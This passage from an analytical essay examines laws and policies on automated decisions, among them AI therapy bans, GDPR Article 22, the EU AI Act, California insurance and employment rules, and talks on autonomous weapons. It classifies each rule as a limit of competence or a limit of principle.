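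The two surveys asked about different things, so the British figure doesn't show that adults rely on chatbots more than young Americans do. People who found the advice helpful also didn't necessarily get better. Still, a rule on AI therapy affects something millions of people already do, which was not the case when Weizenbaum proposed his ban.

These figures give force to the argument that a ban leaves some people with no help at all:

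1. Many people in distress have no prospect of seeing a human therapist.
2. A chatbot would help some of them.
3. A ban takes away the chatbot without providing a therapist.
4. So a ban leaves those people worse off.

D'Amato made the core of this argument in 1977. In 2025 TechNet, an industry group whose members include Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, used a version of it against a different California bill, which concerned children's use of companion chatbots. According to Tech Policy Press's *Newsom Sides With Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff*, TechNet said the bill threatened students' access to "crisis response interventions" and potentially life-saving treatments. The argument could still be right even though TechNet's members had money at stake.

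The first premise is hard to dispute. Even *SB 903* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of California's vetoed bill, attributes the rapid spread of AI for mental health partly to an overburdened care system. It also mentions "tragic outcomes" involving companion chatbots that purported to give therapeutic advice, which is a reason to doubt the second premise for people in danger. Trials support that premise for milder problems but provide little evidence about unsupervised use in a crisis.

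The third premise loses some of its force against the actual laws because they mostly restrict products that companies offer as therapy. A person in Illinois with no therapist can still use a general chatbot. She loses the chance to use something better, perhaps a program with a tested method and staff who step in when she mentions suicide. That is a smaller loss than having no help at all, but it is a strange result for a safety law. An exception for tested products, like the one in California's bill, would avoid much of this loss, though clearance takes time and money.

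States have also begun to regulate the general and companion chatbots that people actually use. Moen counts twelve laws in eleven states that require companion chatbots to refer suicidal users to crisis services and to tell users that they are talking to an AI. The disclosure requirement addresses Weizenbaum's complaint that a machine listener would lie to lonely people, but it doesn't help users who already know they are talking to an AI and have nobody else.

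### Automated decisions in Europe

The best-known general rule on machine decisions is Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since May 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way, as a loan refusal can. It binds companies and most public bodies that process personal data.

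An organisation may still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person have a human step in, give their side and contest the result. So in many ordinary cases Article 22 works as a right to human review, although it is worded like a ban.

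The word "solely" creates a loophole, because an organisation could add an employee who approves whatever the program recommends. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA only produced scores, and banks decided whether to lend. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank relied heavily on it.

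That ruling is a good legal answer to the problem Friedman and Kahn saw in APACHE, because the test is how people use the output, not what the organisation calls it. But a rejected borrower can't easily find out how often her bank departs from the score. Even if she learned that the bank follows it 99 times in 100, the bank could say its staff had checked each case and agreed.

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, covers courts more directly. It classifies as high-risk any AI system meant to help judges research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a case. Companies may still sell such systems, and courts may use them. The Act's preamble states that the final decision must remain "a human-driven activity", but a preamble guides how judges interpret a law and isn't an enforceable ban by itself.

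The enforceable part of the Act requires a kind of human sign-off. Makers must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse the output, and stop the system. This is more carefully designed than a simple signature requirement. But designers can only make it possible to override the system, and a judge with sixty files on her desk may still not do it. The Act also requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

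These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest, and under that timetable they would not yet apply in December 2026. Since February 2025, it has been illegal to use AI to predict, solely from profiling or personality traits, whether a person will commit a crime. This ban would not clearly cover a score like COMPAS, which also draws on a defendant's criminal record.

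The judiciary of England and Wales has used guidance instead of legislation. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders*, first issued in December 2023 and since revised, applies to judges and their staff. It accepts the use of AI for summarising text and for administrative work, but doesn't recommend it for legal research or analysis. That advice rests largely on the tools' errors, such as invented cases, so it should change as the tools improve. Judges are personally responsible for whatever they issue in their own name, and would remain so even if the tools stopped making such errors.

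### Medical care and work in California

California has a much firmer rule for health insurance. Since January 2025, the Physicians Make Decisions Act has barred health plans and disability insurers from letting software deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue may make those decisions. The law applies to insurers, so it doesn't stop a hospital from using software to diagnose patients.

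The rule applies only to denials, so software may still approve care. That makes sense, because a wrong denial can harm the patient's health, while a wrong approval costs the insurer money. Letting software approve requests may also improve the human review of the rest. A clinician with ten hours to review 1,000 requests has 36 seconds for each. If software approves 800 of them, she has three minutes for each of the remaining 200. But she may treat those 200 as already rejected by the software and lean towards refusing them.

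Newsom signed several related laws on the day he vetoed the therapy bill. One of them, SB 947, bars employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) reports that the state's business lobby objected to "overly broad definitions or undefined standards". The lobby has a point about "solely", which raises the same difficulty as in Europe, because a manager could arguably comply by spending ten seconds on each dismissal.

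The Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) lists two more limits. One protects the right of doctors and other licensed providers to use their professional judgement when AI is part of a patient's care. The other forbids lawyers from handing core legal work, such as drafting briefs, entirely to AI. California laws signed in September ordinarily take effect the following January, so these are probably not yet in force as of December 2026.

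The rule about doctors protects them as well as their patients. It could cause deaths in a hospital where overrides add more errors than they remove, but it is still a sensible default as long as doctors are blamed for a program's mistakes.

### Weapons and military decisions

No treaty specifically forbids autonomous weapons, which identify, select and attack targets without human intervention. In November 2026 the 128 states that belong to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva to decide whether to negotiate one. They can act only by consensus, and the United States and Russia were among those opposed. According to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the states gave a group of government experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to draw up an international instrument, but put off deciding whether it will be binding.

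The decision therefore obliges diplomats to keep working but doesn't limit any army. The conference's Swiss chair called it a significant achievement after more than ten years of talks. A diplomat from a country that wanted new laws told Reuters that the decision was "disappointing but could have been much worse" (The News International, *'Killer robots'*, 2026). Some observers want to start a process outside the convention, where no single state could block an agreement. That would produce a treaty sooner, but probably without the countries that make the most weapons.

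The states disagreed about whether new law is needed. Russia argued that the existing laws of war already cover autonomous weapons. Those laws require armies to distinguish soldiers from civilians, and a machine that did this reliably would meet that requirement, so Russia's position allows only a limit of competence. Most governments taking part replied that those laws were not designed for automated targeting. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants binding rules that preserve "meaningful human control" over the use of force. Diplomats can support that phrase either as a limit of principle or just because they believe people make fewer terrible mistakes.

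The United States and China may have reached their own understanding that same month. According to Voice of America, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. That agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks. By contrast, the White House's published account of President Biden's November 2024 meeting with Xi included their affirmation that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

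Neither side can hold the other to an unwritten understanding, and no one outside the talks can say what this one forbids. "Involved" is also a very weak word, since it covers even the Patriot operators who had ten seconds to veto the computer's choice of target. The understanding may still have some value, because an officer who wants to keep people in charge of a system can now cite it.

### How the rules treat a better machine

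One can tell which kind of limit a rule expresses by asking what would happen under it if the machine became much better than people. California's vetoed therapy bill would have let a program converse with patients if it got FDA clearance. That limit of competence is close to what McCarthy wanted in 1976, when he asked only for medicine's usual tests. Volokh's blind panel would set the same kind of limit for judges.

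Illinois's law has no such route. A program that outperformed every therapist in the state would still be illegal as a therapist, so the rule is in effect a limit of principle. Yet the law's stated purpose, to protect people from "unlicensed or unqualified providers", including unregulated AI, reflects a worry about competence. Legislators probably doubted today's chatbots and wrote a rule without an end date. If those doubts go away, they will have to amend the law or justify it on other grounds.

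California's insurance rule fits neither category well. It would still apply if the software were perfectly accurate, but its main justification doesn't depend on any special human regard for patients. An insurer saves money when it refuses care, and software lets it refuse thousands of requests in an afternoon. Requiring a clinician slows refusals and puts a professional's licence at risk. The rule limits the insurer's power more than the computer's role, and none of the philosophers' main arguments quite captures that.

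Disclosure rules also fit neither category, because they still let the machine decide. The right to human review in Article 22 is closer to the moral right that Susienka defends, since it belongs to the affected person however accurate the program is. But that person may get a human reviewer only after the machine has decided, while Susienka wants someone to bear the weight of the decision when it is made. Huq would accept the review and ask whether the reviewer is any better than the program.

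According to Catholic World News, Pope Leo XIV told AI scientists on 30 October 2026 that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human oversight. He also warned that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility. This is a limit of principle, because the worry about responsibility would remain even if the machines improved. It is milder than Weizenbaum's limit, though. Under it, a judge could still oversee a program that proposes sentences, while Weizenbaum wanted computers kept out of sentencing.

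The Pope added that many of the ethical principles are already known, and that people now need institutions to put them into practice. He is too optimistic about the principles, given how much Susienka and Huq disagree. But institutions are needed, as he says, and a court can give judges enough time to read the file without first settling that dispute.

Moor's only limit in principle was that people must set the basic values themselves, and these rules barely address it. The laws on therapy, insurance and dismissal specify who must make or approve a decision, but not who chooses the priorities a program uses to recommend one. A doctor could satisfy a sign-off rule by approving every allocation of an intensive-care bed, even if no one at the hospital had chosen the program's priorities.
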